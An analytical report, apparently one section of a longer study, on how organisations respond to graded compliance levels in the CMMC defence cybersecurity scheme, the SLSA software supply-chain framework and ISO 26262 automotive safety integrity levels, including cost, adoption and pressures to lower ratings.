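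According to the Cyber AB, about 2,000 contractors had obtained level 2 certificates from assessment companies by August 2026. Poireault reports that the department had expected roughly 80,000 to need one, so about 2.5% of the expected number were certified. The Cyber AB gives no figure for level 3, which the government assesses, and level 1 involves no outside certificate.

Phase II had not begun, and many of the other 97.5% may have met the requirements without yet paying anyone to confirm it, so the figure does not show that they had settled at a lower level. The 2,000 sought confirmation early, either because they expected the deadline to hold or because a customer had already asked for it.

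The firms also could not all have been certified in time. If 80,000 firms need an assessment every three years, assessors must complete about 26,700 a year, roughly twenty times the average pace since early 2025. The Cyber AB counts just over 110 assessment companies, so each would have to do about 240 assessments a year, and the rules require at least three certified assessors for each assessment. But the number of certified assessors grew from 633 in December 2025 to over 1,100 by August 2026, and the Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, when the rollout was due to finish. In March 2026, GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage and that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme.

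The department asked contractors and others what to change. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that it received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which supported the pause. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarizes reporting by Federal News Network, describes the options a department task force then drew up, including more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II. As of 30 October, the department had not adopted any of them or set a new deadline.

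### What a level costs

Published cost estimates for level 2 differ almost sixfold because they cover different things. The Pentagon estimates that a small company's first outside assessment costs about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of this goes to the assessment company and the rest covers the contractor's own preparation and time, according to CSIS. The estimate leaves out the cost of the security itself, on the reasoning that contractors should have had it since 2017. SBA (2026), the government's small-business agency, which supported the suspension, estimates the total cost of compliance at up to $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment.

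If the SBA's two figures describe similar firms, replacing the outside assessment with a self-assessment saves about 35% of the cost, and the assessor's fee is only about 5% of it. Most of the expense comes from requirements that the suspension left in place. A contractor whose costs fall by much more than a third has probably not put the required security in place.

The responses to the department are consistent with this. Hive Systems reports that internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. It says respondents often cited software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also cited the price of outside assessments.

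The costs are also harder on newcomers. A firm seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete, while an established supplier already has a compliant network. On a fixed-price contract, the newcomer has to recover that spending through its bid. CSIS suggests ten-year loans or grants for small firms, which would address the upfront cost without lowering the required level.

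The Cyber AB replies that small businesses can reach level 2, since about 80% of its assessment companies are small and had to meet the same requirements. This is some evidence, but these firms specialize in security assessments, and even so not every candidate passed. A machine shop with one part-time IT person would find it much harder.

The Cyber AB suggests that the department could abolish Level 1 if protecting ordinary contract information is not worth what nearly every small contractor spends on it. Assessment companies would lose no work, because contractors assess themselves at that level.

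### Going above the assigned level

Some firms reach a higher level than their work requires, usually because a customer insists. CSIS found that main contractors, and some government buyers, increasingly ask for level 2 from small subcontractors that do not handle controlled information. A main contractor may not know whether it will need to share such information later, and asking for level 2 protects it if it does. These subcontractors are being asked for a higher level than the present risk warrants, which is the opposite of what the settling hypothesis predicts.

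Harper reports complaints that the Defense Department marks controlled information inconsistently, although the level a contract requires depends on those markings. By September 2025, training for the officials who set levels had barely started. GAO notes that 267 people had completed the introductory course, while the program office's goal of training 70% of the intended staff within a year would have required about 113,000.

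The suspension gives a rough indication of what contractors do when the buyer stops requiring an outside certificate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC services. Most respondents already had level 2 certification or were still working towards it, and cybersecurity spending was largely unchanged. The respondents are probably keener on certification than most contractors, and many may expect the requirement to return. The number of new certificates issued each month since July would be better evidence.

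A contractor that makes a significant change to a certified network must pay for another complete assessment, even if its three-year certificate is still valid. The Cyber AB calls this an "acute disincentive" to modernize or improve security, and proposes that assessors check only what has changed. The rule is meant to keep certificates accurate, but it can discourage firms from improving their security beyond the certified level. It is unknown how many firms have put off improvements for this reason.

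The requirements have also been slow to rise. NIST published a new revision of the 110 requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous one, from 2020. The Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that they could need up to a year to update courses and exams after a rule change.

### Avoiding a higher level

A contractor can reduce the cost of level 2 by limiting how much of its business has to meet it. Contractors usually do this by keeping controlled information in a separate, closely guarded set of systems, often called an enclave, so that the rest of the company falls outside the assessment. The Cyber AB did this itself, using a dedicated government version of Microsoft's cloud software. The Pentagon has been piloting shared enclaves for small companies, so it clearly does not consider the practice cheating.

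An enclave can improve security because fewer people and machines come near the sensitive data. But a level 2 certificate may then cover only a small part of a company, much as a CMMI rating may cover only one division. The assessment would not cover an attack that stops production in the rest of the company. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made a related criticism in September 2026. Harper quotes her as saying that CMMC was "all about … data" and did nothing to make manufacturing lines resilient.

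The other way to avoid level 2 is to leave defence work altogether, and the department gave this as a main reason for the suspension. SBA says the pressures of CMMC caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defence work, which groups firms that left with firms that only considered it. GAO was more cautious and listed the departure of small businesses as a possibility.

Some suppliers will probably leave at these prices, especially those for which defence is a small part of sales. Like firm C in the earlier example, they would find Level 2 unprofitable. The effect on security depends on which suppliers leave. Losing one with a badly protected network removes a weak point, but the department may also lose a part that nobody else makes. To measure the effect, the department would need to count the suppliers that stopped bidding after November 2025 and separate them by the level their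 contracts required. Neither SBA nor GAO gives such a count.

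## Software supply-chain security levels (SLSA)

Most programs contain components that other people wrote. Developers download these as finished packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and rarely compare a package with its source code. An attacker can therefore leave the source code clean and tamper with the package on its way to the user. The current SLSA specification gives two well-known cases, neither of which would have been caught by reviewing the source code. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the company's build platform, the system that turns source code into a finished program, and made it add malicious code during each build. In the Codecov attack, intruders used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location where users downloaded the product.

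Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of graded guidelines against tampering in the software supply chain. It dates from 2021 and belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It relies on provenance, a record of who built a package, how, and from which source code. A user who knows where a project normally builds its releases can check the record and reject a package built elsewhere.

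Each project chooses its own SLSA level, rather than having a buyer assign one as the Defense Department does with CMMC. Specialists vet a small number of build platforms, and software then automatically checks whether each package came from one of them, so projects usually don't need a visit from an appraisal team.

### One package, level by level

SLSA's *Motivating example* takes the official Docker image of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, through all the levels of the framework's first version. A Docker image is a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The example is hypothetical, but Lodato (2021) asked curl's maintainers in *SLSA and HOWTO (not) backdoor curl* whether they were interested in following the framework.

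The recipe for building the image is in a public repository. The build also pulls in a base operating system, 16 packages and a file of security certificates from curl's website. At the start, nothing reliably connects the finished image to its recipe. Someone with one developer's stolen credentials might upload a malicious image directly, make the build system use an unofficial recipe, or change the official one.

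| Level (first version) | What the image's maintainer must do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Automate the build and produce provenance for every release | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | Keep the source under version control and build on a hosted service that signs the provenance | Someone replacing the image after the build |
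| 3 | Use source and build platforms that meet set security standards | Tampering during the build, for example from another build on the same platform |
| 4 | Have a second person review every change, and declare every input to the build in advance | One person slipping malicious code into the source, and inputs that nobody has recorded |

Level 1 takes little work for curl because its build was already automated, so the maintainer only has to add a tool that writes the record. But an attacker can forge that record as easily as the maintainer can produce it. At level 2, a hosted service signs the record, so an attacker who uploads a different image lacks a valid signature for it. Level 4 requires a "hermetic" build, which cannot fetch anything the maintainer has not declared. In the example, the certificate file first appears in the provenance at this level.

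Even then, the level covers only the image. The package containing curl's code could still be at level 0, and an attacker who altered that package could get malicious code into a level 4 image. SLSA's designers accepted this deliberately, because if a package's level could be no higher than those of its components, its maintainer would have to wait for every supplier further up the chain to improve before getting any credit.

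The first version of SLSA gave mixed advice about stopping below the top level. *Security levels* called level 4 "the ideal end state" and the lower levels "milestones", and warned that reaching the ideal could take years. It also told owners of low-risk software that they "can stop when they're comfortable". That permission is reasonable if owners can judge their risk, but the maintainer of a free package often doesn't know who uses it. In the attack on event-stream, an npm package, the malicious code reached users through a component that had looked harmless.

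### Removing the top level

Version 1.0 replaced the first version in April 2023. It removed level 4 and dropped the source-code requirements from the lower levels, leaving roughly the build and provenance part of the old levels 1 to 3. The SLSA project described the result as "less ambitious".

One of the two reasons it gave was that the requirements for source code and hermetic builds were likely to need further changes, and the project preferred to release "a small but stable base" that adopters could rely on. In *1.0 proposal and next steps*, a message to the working group, Lock (2022) had proposed dropping level 4 for much the same purpose, to signal with confidence that the specification was ready for adoption. He also suggested keeping a draft of level 4 on the website so that people who knew the old scheme would not be surprised to see it missing.

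The other reason was that, to reach a level in the first version, a project had to meet requirements in several unrelated areas at once. A project with strict code review but no provenance was at level 0 (OWASP's SAMM avoids this by scoring each practice separately). Version 1.0 therefore introduced tracks, each with its own levels for one area. It contained only a Build Track, with a Source Track and a Build Level 4 planned for later. OpenSSF expected tracks to make adoption easier (*Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments*, 2023).

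This change may have been an honest correction of an unreachable top level, or it may have lowered the top level to what adopters had already achieved. Some of the old level 4 requirements were out of reach for many projects. A package with one maintainer has no second person to review changes, and hermetic builds are hard for any project whose build downloads things from the internet. But some organizations could meet level 4. SUSE's *SLSA*, a guide from a company that makes a version of Linux, describes how its build service meets the level 4 requirements. A large company with its own build service is not typical, but a top level does not have to suit typical projects.

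A different problem with the second reading is that some organizations had not reached even level 1. Nine security-minded companies studied in 2022 and 2023 had barely begun work on delivering provenance, which level 1 requires. Lowering the top level to match those companies would have removed almost all of the scheme. The SLSA project's stated reason also concerned the state of the text, not whether anyone could comply with it.

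The later history of the postponed requirements is better evidence of the project's intentions. In its coverage of version 1.0, the security company ReversingLabs quoted one expert who thought some of them would have to return. The source-code requirements took two and a half years to do so. Version 1.2, released in November 2025 and still current in December 2026, added a Source Track covering how developers write, review and manage code. According to the release notes (SLSA, 2025), the track is much more thorough than the first version's treatment of the subject. The final SLSA announcement says version 1.2 is backwards compatible, so projects could keep the build levels they already had.

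Build Level 4 has not come back. Version 1.2 discusses it only as a possibility that "may or may not" include requirements such as hermetic and reproducible builds. (A build is reproducible if repeating it gives an identical file.) By November 2026, the working draft of SLSA's *Future directions* had stopped listing it. The draft of the next version proposes new tracks for build environments and dependencies, which may take over some of Level 4's purpose. The 2023 change was a correction that the project followed through on for source code, but for builds it increasingly looks like a permanent lowering of the top level, even if nobody intended that at the time. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, whose upper levels also began undefined, carry a similar risk.

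The current specification gives firmer advice than the first on which level projects should reach. It recommends Build Level 1 for projects that want some quick benefits without changing how they work, Level 2 for those waiting for their build platform to improve, and Level 3 for "most software releases". A project that stays at Level 1 or 2 when a Level 3 platform is available to it now usually falls short of this advice. Under the old wording, a low-risk project could stay at those levels and still follow the advice.

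The working draft of the SLSA specification would also give projects visible credit for progress between levels, which currently earns none. Its "Verified Properties" would let a project show that it has a particular control without meeting the level's other requirements. A project might then collect the easy properties and never complete a level, but users would see which protections it has.

### How far organizations have got

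*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) studied nine companies in the United States and Europe through interviews with 61 practitioners. All nine companies had mature security groups and an active interest in supply-chain risk. The study scored each company on 73 tasks, giving 0 if the company had not started a task, 0.25 if it was experimenting, and so on up to 1 for full adoption.

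| Task | Average score across nine companies |
|---|---|
| Authentication in the development environment | 1.00 |
| Automated security scanning | 0.97 |
| Security review of code | 0.58 |
| Delivering provenance | 0.08 |
| Reproducible builds | 0.03 |

An average of 0.03 means that one company was experimenting with reproducible builds and the other eight had not begun. The provenance average is consistent with three companies running experiments. These were leading companies, and some wanted to sell to the US government, which was beginning to require such evidence. Williams and Migues suggest that practitioners may still have seen this evidence as a compliance checkbox that nobody strictly enforced. The interviews date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are older than the paper and provide little evidence about later changes.

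The Rust Foundation's *SLSA++ A Survey of Software Supply Chain Security Practices and Beliefs*, a 2022 survey of 167 software professionals, found a similar gap in a broader group. Respondents rated ten practices on how often they used them, how helpful they were and how difficult they were. Most reported fairly widespread use of a central build service and of builds that run in a fresh, isolated environment. Two-person review, vulnerability scanning, lists of components and digital signatures were the next most used. Reproducible builds, hermetic builds and provenance were used least. The sample was not representative, but over 30% had never heard of SLSA, so it was not made up of enthusiasts.

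The first version of SLSA required provenance at level 1 and two-person review only at level 4, although two-person review was the more common practice in this ranking. Some organizations were probably at level 0 while already doing part of the work for level 4. The later division into tracks helps these organizations, but the Build Track still starts with provenance.

For every practice in the survey, respondents who found it more helpful used it more. Surprisingly, no practice showed a statistically significant link between how hard respondents found it and how much they used it. The survey report concludes that "where there is a will, there is a way", which seems too strong. The three practices that respondents rated hardest were also the three they used least, so difficulty may well matter when comparing one practice with another. People who already use a practice also have a reason to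 call it helpful.

Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues give more weight to difficulty in *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (2024). They collected 1,523 discussions of SLSA from 233 software repositories on GitHub between June 2021 and September 2023. They grouped the discussions by topic with a statistical model and read 179 of them closely.

| Difficulty | Discussions | Share |
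|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | 59% |
| Unclear definitions and documentation | 357 | 23% |
| Limited feasibility, such as checking provenance or finding a second reviewer | 219 | 14% |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | 3% |

The complaints about implementation were often about mundane problems, such as tools failing without an error message or updates breaking things that had worked. One user had to guess how to refer to the finished file. Only 19 discussions concerned two-person review, perhaps because few projects had got far enough for it to matter. All of these repositories belonged to the SLSA project or used its tools, so the sample largely excludes people who saw no point in SLSA, and the 3% figure for unclear relevance is probably too low.

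Some of the practitioners wanted the levels to work like a game in which producers compete to reach higher ones, which is the behavior the climbing hypothesis predicts. This competition had barely begun at the nine companies that Williams and Migues studied. Tamanna and colleagues also cite an analysis of 90 Java, Python and npm projects in which most of the top projects struggled to meet SLSA's core requirements. From this evidence, failing to reach the lowest level looks like a bigger problem than settling there.

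### When the platform produces the provenance

If complicated tools are the main obstacle, a registry or build service can remove it by producing the provenance itself. PyPI offers the best test of this. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) describes PyPI's "trusted publishing", in which a maintainer registers an automated workflow and PyPI accepts uploads from it without the maintainer's own credentials. In November 2024, PyPI (2024) announced support for attestations, which are signed records that link a file to the source repository, workflow and exact version of the code that produced it.

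Maintainers who used trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool got these attestations by default. Sigstore, the project behind the signing technology, stressed that they did not have to change anything or manage any keys. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the feature, said the same in *Attestations* (2024). Willison reported in *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that hundreds of his packages were already using the system because he had set them up from templates.

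By the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded that year. PyPI's figures from November 2025 show that this share had been rising even as total uploads grew from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025. The share with attestations is probably somewhat lower, because attestations were the default only in the standard tool. Even so, a practice that professionals had ranked among the hardest in 2022 had become automatic for a large group of maintainers, many of whom probably never thought about SLSA.

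Provenance is rare among Java packages, which have no such default. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025) found SLSA provenance for only 2 of 1,198 packages (0.17%) from Maven, the main Java ecosystem. Yet publishers there do take a security step when they have to, because Maven's registry, Maven Central, requires a cryptographic signature on every file. A compulsory step can still add little security. When PyPI reviewed the older kind of signature that its users had uploaded, it found many that nobody could verify, and it now rejects any attestation that fails verification.

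The figures for whole registries are much lower. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations or similar records for 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, across npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. This is consistent with PyPI's 20%, which counts uploads, because active projects upload often. Abandoned packages still count in the registry-wide figures, and a default cannot change releases published years earlier.

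npm has supported provenance since April 2023, when GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) presented a version in SLSA's format. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* checked 27 of the most downloaded packages and found that about half did not use trusted publishing. Commit sells package scores and the sample is tiny, but the share that did use it is still far above the rate for ordinary packages. Maintainers of popular packages have more help and face more pressure, so tools are not the whole explanation. Neither count covers npm both before and after a change of default, so the main evidence is PyPI, where many uploads come from GitHub's build service.

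Tooling does seem to influence projects more than ambition does, but only if they already use a publishing method that the tooling supports. PyPI's default gave attestations only to maintainers who had chosen trusted publishing, not to those still uploading by hand. The survey's finding about perceived usefulness may matter more for that second group.

The default comes closest to Build Level 2, because a hosted service runs the build and the record is signed with the workflow's identity. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing secret away from the steps that the project writes. A maintainer cannot add these protections alone. In the current specification, the only extra requirement for the producer at Level 3 is to use a platform that meets that level. Level 2 exists partly so that projects can move to hosted platforms while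 the platforms' owners work on meeting Level 3.

SLSA differs from CMMI and CMMC, where each organization pays for its own next level. If one large build service made its default meet Level 3, thousands of projects could reach that level without any work by their maintainers. Otherwise, most of those projects will probably stay at Level 2, and it would be odd to say their maintainers had settled for it.

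Automatically generated provenance protects users only if somebody checks it. Level 2 asks consumers to confirm that the provenance is authentic, but Williams and Migues found that companies were not yet using this kind of evidence from their suppliers. Provenance alone is also less valuable than the adoption figures might suggest. When Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild published packages from source, attestations helped, but mostly because the projects that had them also followed better development practices.

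Registries can go further than setting a default by removing older options. After Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages, GitHub announced that it would retire an older type of upload token, shorten the life of others and speed up the move to trusted publishing, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. That would bring a level that developers now choose much closer to a requirement. The blog Adventures in Nodeland proposes a stricter rule for the packages where an attack would do the most damage, such as the top 0.1% by downloads. A second maintainer would have to approve each new version before it could be published. This resembles the two-person rule of the old level 4, but it would apply only to high-risk packages, so lone maintainers of minor ones would not have to find a partner.

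## Automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL)

Software now helps to brake, steer and accelerate cars, and a fault in it can kill people. ISO 26262, an international standard published in 2011 and revised in 2018, sets out how car makers should guard against such faults in electrical and electronic systems. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest, and determine how carefully engineers must develop each function. Functions that need only the maker's ordinary quality procedures are labelled QM, for "quality management".

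The car maker's engineers rate how dangerous each malfunction would be, and those ratings determine the ASIL. Nobody picks the level directly, so a maker that wants to do less work needs a lower rating.

### From hazard to level

The engineers list the ways a function could malfunction and the driving situations in which a malfunction would be dangerous. They then rate each combination on three scales. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell et al., 2017) defines the scales.

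| Rating | Severity (S): possible harm | Exposure (E): how often the dangerous situation arises | Controllability (C): who could usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% of drivers |
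| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% of drivers |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. A very rare fault still gets E4 if it would be dangerous on almost every drive.

The standard uses a lookup table to turn the ratings into a level, but adding up the three numbers gives the same result, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A hazard with a lower total, or a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one leads to D, three to C, six to B, eight to A and the other 18 to QM.

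Suppose a fault could turn the steering wheel while the car is moving at high speed. People could die (S3), the car travels at that speed on almost every drive (E4), and most drivers could not react in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the level is D. Engineers could lower the level without changing the steering system. If they can argue that 90% of drivers would hold the car in its lane, controllability becomes C2 and the level drops to C. If they also argue that the fault is dangerous only in a situation that arises about once a month, exposure becomes E3 and the level drops to B.

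Level D hazards include airbags that inflate without a crash and some kinds of unwanted braking, acceleration or steering, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). Failed brake lights are a level B hazard.

Dropping from level D to level B saves a good deal of work. At both levels, the standard highly recommends testing each software unit against its requirements and checking its interfaces. At level D, it also highly recommends deliberately introducing faults, measuring the software's resource use and comparing the code's behaviour with that of the model behind it, but at level B it only recommends these three. Khastgir and colleagues say that the comparison with the model, which the standard highly recommends from level C upwards, adds considerable cost.

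### Pressure on the rating

The standard prescribes the work for each level, so a team that needs to save money gains more by disputing the rating than the work. Khastgir and colleagues write that development costs mean the industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values", and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) quotes the same passage, so the two papers represent one expert opinion. Neither gives an example of a company that lowered a rating to save money. An AI developer has a similar incentive to avoid declaring that its model has crossed a capability threshold, for instance under Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

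*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) makes an argument of this kind. Its analysis rated some hazards at level C, mostly because of high exposure ratings. It says these levels make testing and development more expensive, and concludes that "unnecessarily high ratings should be avoided". Part of the reasoning is sound, because cars seldom travel at high speed on city roads. But it also relies on how rarely the triggers of the malfunction occur, which the definition of exposure excludes. The paper is a published argument for lower ratings, but it doesn't show that any car went on sale with one.

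Exposure can also fall because of how engineers describe the driving situation. *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2012), which draws on the writers' work at a maker of in-wheel electric motors, gives the example of a car on a motorway in fine weather. Exposure is E4 for the people in the car, but it could be E0 or E1 for cyclists, who hardly ever ride there. Rating the two groups separately is reasonable, but Ellims and Monkhouse were unsure how far engineers should take this, and warned against "salami slicing" down to a lower level.

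The arithmetic shows why. Take a fault with ratings of S3 and C3 that is dangerous on any fast road, and therefore on almost every drive. It is at level D. An analyst could replace "fast road" with a few dozen narrower situations, such as a fast road in heavy rain or a fast road at dusk with a lorry ahead. If each of them arises about once a month, each gets E3 and level C, although the car spends as much time at risk as before. Chrysakis, Monkhouse and Kanarachos (2015), in *Vehicle Controllability Assessment Using Detailed Multibody Vehicle Simulations*, describe the same side effect of detailed situations. (Monkhouse is an author of both papers.)

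The boundaries between the exposure classes are also open to interpretation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that exposure can mean either how often a situation arises or what share of the operating time it takes up, and questions where "a few times per year" ends and "once a month" begins. A situation that arises eight times a year could reasonably be rated E2 or E3, and the choice changes the result by one level.

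Ellims and Monkhouse regard severity and exposure as largely fixed once the situation is fixed, which leaves controllability as the one rating that developers can influence. In 89 test runs, Ellims and Monkhouse made one wheel motor produce unwanted torque and measured how quickly the driver corrected the steering. Drivers generally reacted within half a second. At 600 newton metres, the car reached the limit that earlier research had found drivers could tolerate. A maker can justify a lower rating by changing the design to keep faulty torque below that limit, which makes the fault easier to control, but not by simply assuming that drivers will cope. Boeing's "Major" rating for MCAS depended on an assumption of that kind.

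A fault's rating also depends on the test conditions. Chrysakis and colleagues simulated a motor fault in a bend at 150 km/h. The simulated driver kept control on a dry road, but on a more slippery one the car went out of control unless its electronic stability control was working. An analyst who considered only the dry road would have rated the fault too low.

### How far engineers disagree

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experts give the same hazard the same level. All 12 experts had experience of automotive safety assessment, and eight had taken part in international technical committee discussions about ISO 26262. They worked in three groups of four and rated two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. Each group had 25 minutes per round to agree on its ratings, and some members changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers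 gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability.

| Round | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2, no rules | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3, with rules | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4, with rules | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought that driving into a pedestrian needed no special precautions, while the other two rated it three levels higher. The rules did not help at first because each group interpreted them differently. The groups also disagreed about exposure, for which the researchers had given no rules because they expected everyone to choose E4.

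This is good evidence that the method leaves room for disagreement, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The pod had no steering wheel or pedals, and controllability is hard to rate when nobody is driving. The participants also had little information or time, whereas a car maker's engineers know their product and can spend far longer on it. The groups' ratings differed in both directions, so the study isn't evidence of a bias towards low levels. It suggests, though, that a team under cost pressure could pick a level at the bottom of a wide range and sincerely defend it.

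*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, using 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects. All concern a car that produces drive force when it should not. Two safety engineers reviewed each assessment independently and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. However, the reviewers had trained together on difficult cases and were reviewing assessments that other engineers had already made. The 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings, and the paper gives no separate figure for controllability, where disagreement seems most likely. The two studies are compatible if engineers who share training and examples agree, and engineers from different companies and countries do not.

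One disputed rating can change the result by two levels. In one of the SAFARI cases, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers thought almost any driver could avoid a collision and chose C1, which gave level B, while a language model's rating of C3 gave level D.

That model was too cautious, but the nine models that Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5, also rated some cases too low. They put 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C into QM, and 41.0% when prompted to write out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better, but a company using these models to draft its ratings would have needed to check the drafts carefully.

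### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Decomposition can also give a part of the car a lower level than the hazard, by having two independent parts share a safety requirement. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues explain in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* that QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and that the levels of the two parts must add up to at least the level of the hazard. Two parts at level B can therefore meet a level D requirement. Engineers write each part's level as B(D) to record the original level.

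This is legitimate because the hazard now occurs only if both parts fail. If each of two independent safeguards fails once in a thousand times, they fail together once in a million. *Exploring the Impact of Different Cost Heuristics*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, describes the arithmetic of levels as a simplified version of such calculations.

This is a large simplification, however, because ASILs mainly concern design mistakes, and engineers have no mature way to calculate how likely a software mistake is. Two years before ISO 26262 came out, Ward, Jesty and Rivett (2009), in *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, complained that standards had presented such schemes "without any justification". Using two independent safeguards is a sound principle, but the rule that two Bs equal a D is better understood as a convention than as a measured fact.

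Decomposition depends on the parts being independent. ISO (2018), the part of the standard that sets out decomposition, also covers the analysis of dependent failures, which can affect both parts together. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both parts keep the original level if they are not independent enough.

In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) work through an example in which a motor switching on above a certain speed is a level D hazard. They first consider dividing the software on the main processor into a critical part and an ordinary part. But the two parts would share an operating system, memory and arithmetic unit, and a fault in any of these could make both fail. The hardware would also still have to meet its level D reliability targets, because decomposition does not relax them.

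They prefer a small separate circuit that cuts off the motor above the speed limit. It has its own clock and power supply, runs no software and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. The circuit takes on level D and the main processor drops to QM. This saves money and also looks like good engineering, because the strictest work goes into a part simple enough to check thoroughly. The textbook split into B(D) and B(D) would need two processors with separately designed software, which they reject as "prohibitively expensive".

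D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013), who helped develop the standard, report in *ASIL Decomposition* that engineers apply decomposition in different ways, "not all of which are fully consistent with the intent of the standard". They suggest two reasons. Car makers have to divide a system into pieces to give suppliers requirements, and designers often start with components that already have a level and try to combine them into a system with a higher level. Both practices make it tempting to add up levels without checking that the components really back each other up.

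*Article #299*, on the blog of the safety consultancy FS Micro, quotes a 2012 paper in which Ward and Crozier say they were often asked how to break a level D goal into level B elements. The question is mistaken because it starts from the desired level rather than from a design with two independent safeguards. FS Micro says the question is typical in Japan too, where engineers want a lower level so much that getting it becomes their aim.

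FS Micro's *Article #303* discusses another of Ward and Crozier's examples, in which an engineer treats a car's front and rear steering as two redundant safeguards. If the front wheels jam at full left, the rear wheels can't keep the car on course. Both steering systems also take their commands from the same control unit, so one fault could disable both.

These reports are credible because they come from specialists who worked on the standard or advise companies on it. But the main ones date from 2012 and 2013, when the standard was new, and none covers how common the mistakes were or whether they reached cars on the road.

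### Searching for the cheapest split

Several researchers have written software that looks for the cheapest allocation of levels the rules allow, but they have to assume what each level costs. In *Exploring the Impact of Different Cost Heuristics*, Azevedo and colleagues try two sets of invented costs. The costs for QM, A, B, C and D are 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50 in the first set and 0, 20, 30, 45 and 55 in the second. In both, the cost rises more from B to C than from A to B or from C to D, an idea they took from a LinkedIn discussion among safety engineers.

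| Split of a level D requirement | Cost under the first set | Cost under the second set |
|---|---|---|
| B and B | 20 + 20 = 40 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| C and A | 40 + 10 = 50 | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| D and QM | 50 + 0 = 50 | 55 + 0 = 55 |

The cheapest split changes from B and B to D and QM, even though the two sets of costs are fairly similar. The same thing happened when they applied the costs to an electronic braking system for one wheel, with 24 possible failures. Under the first set, the cheapest allocation cost 390 and put 12 of the failures at level B. Under the second, it cost 585 and put half of those 12 at level D and the other half at QM. (The text rates the hazard of braking with the wrong force at level C, but the published allocations satisfy only level A, the rating in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*.)

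If every failure that contributes to a hazard had to meet the hazard's full level, the same system would cost about 760 under the first set of costs, nearly twice the 390.

Azevedo and colleagues then assumed that high-voltage parts cost five times as much as the processors, and low-voltage parts three times. Under either set of costs, the cheapest allocation now assigned QM to the in-wheel motor's failure to brake and D to the friction brake's failure, so the strictest work went to the part where it cost less. That is acceptable if either brake can stop the wheel alone, but they note that the motor brakes less well at some speeds and when the battery is nearly full.

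Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018), in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, extended the search to all four wheels, using the first set of costs. When they gave each component a single level, as the standard intends, the lowest-cost allocation they found cost 1,020. When they let each kind of failure within a component have its own level, which the standard does not explicitly support, the cost fell about 18%, to 840.

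Both totals leave out the cost of proving that the parts are independent. Parker and colleagues argue that this cost must be well below the savings, because engineers use decomposition to save money. But Favaro and Piovesan found that proving independence sometimes took too much work to be worthwhile. The optimization studies show that engineers care about the cost of levels and that the rules leave them many options, but the studies use invented prices, so they can't show how much a real car maker saves.

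### What keeps ratings from falling

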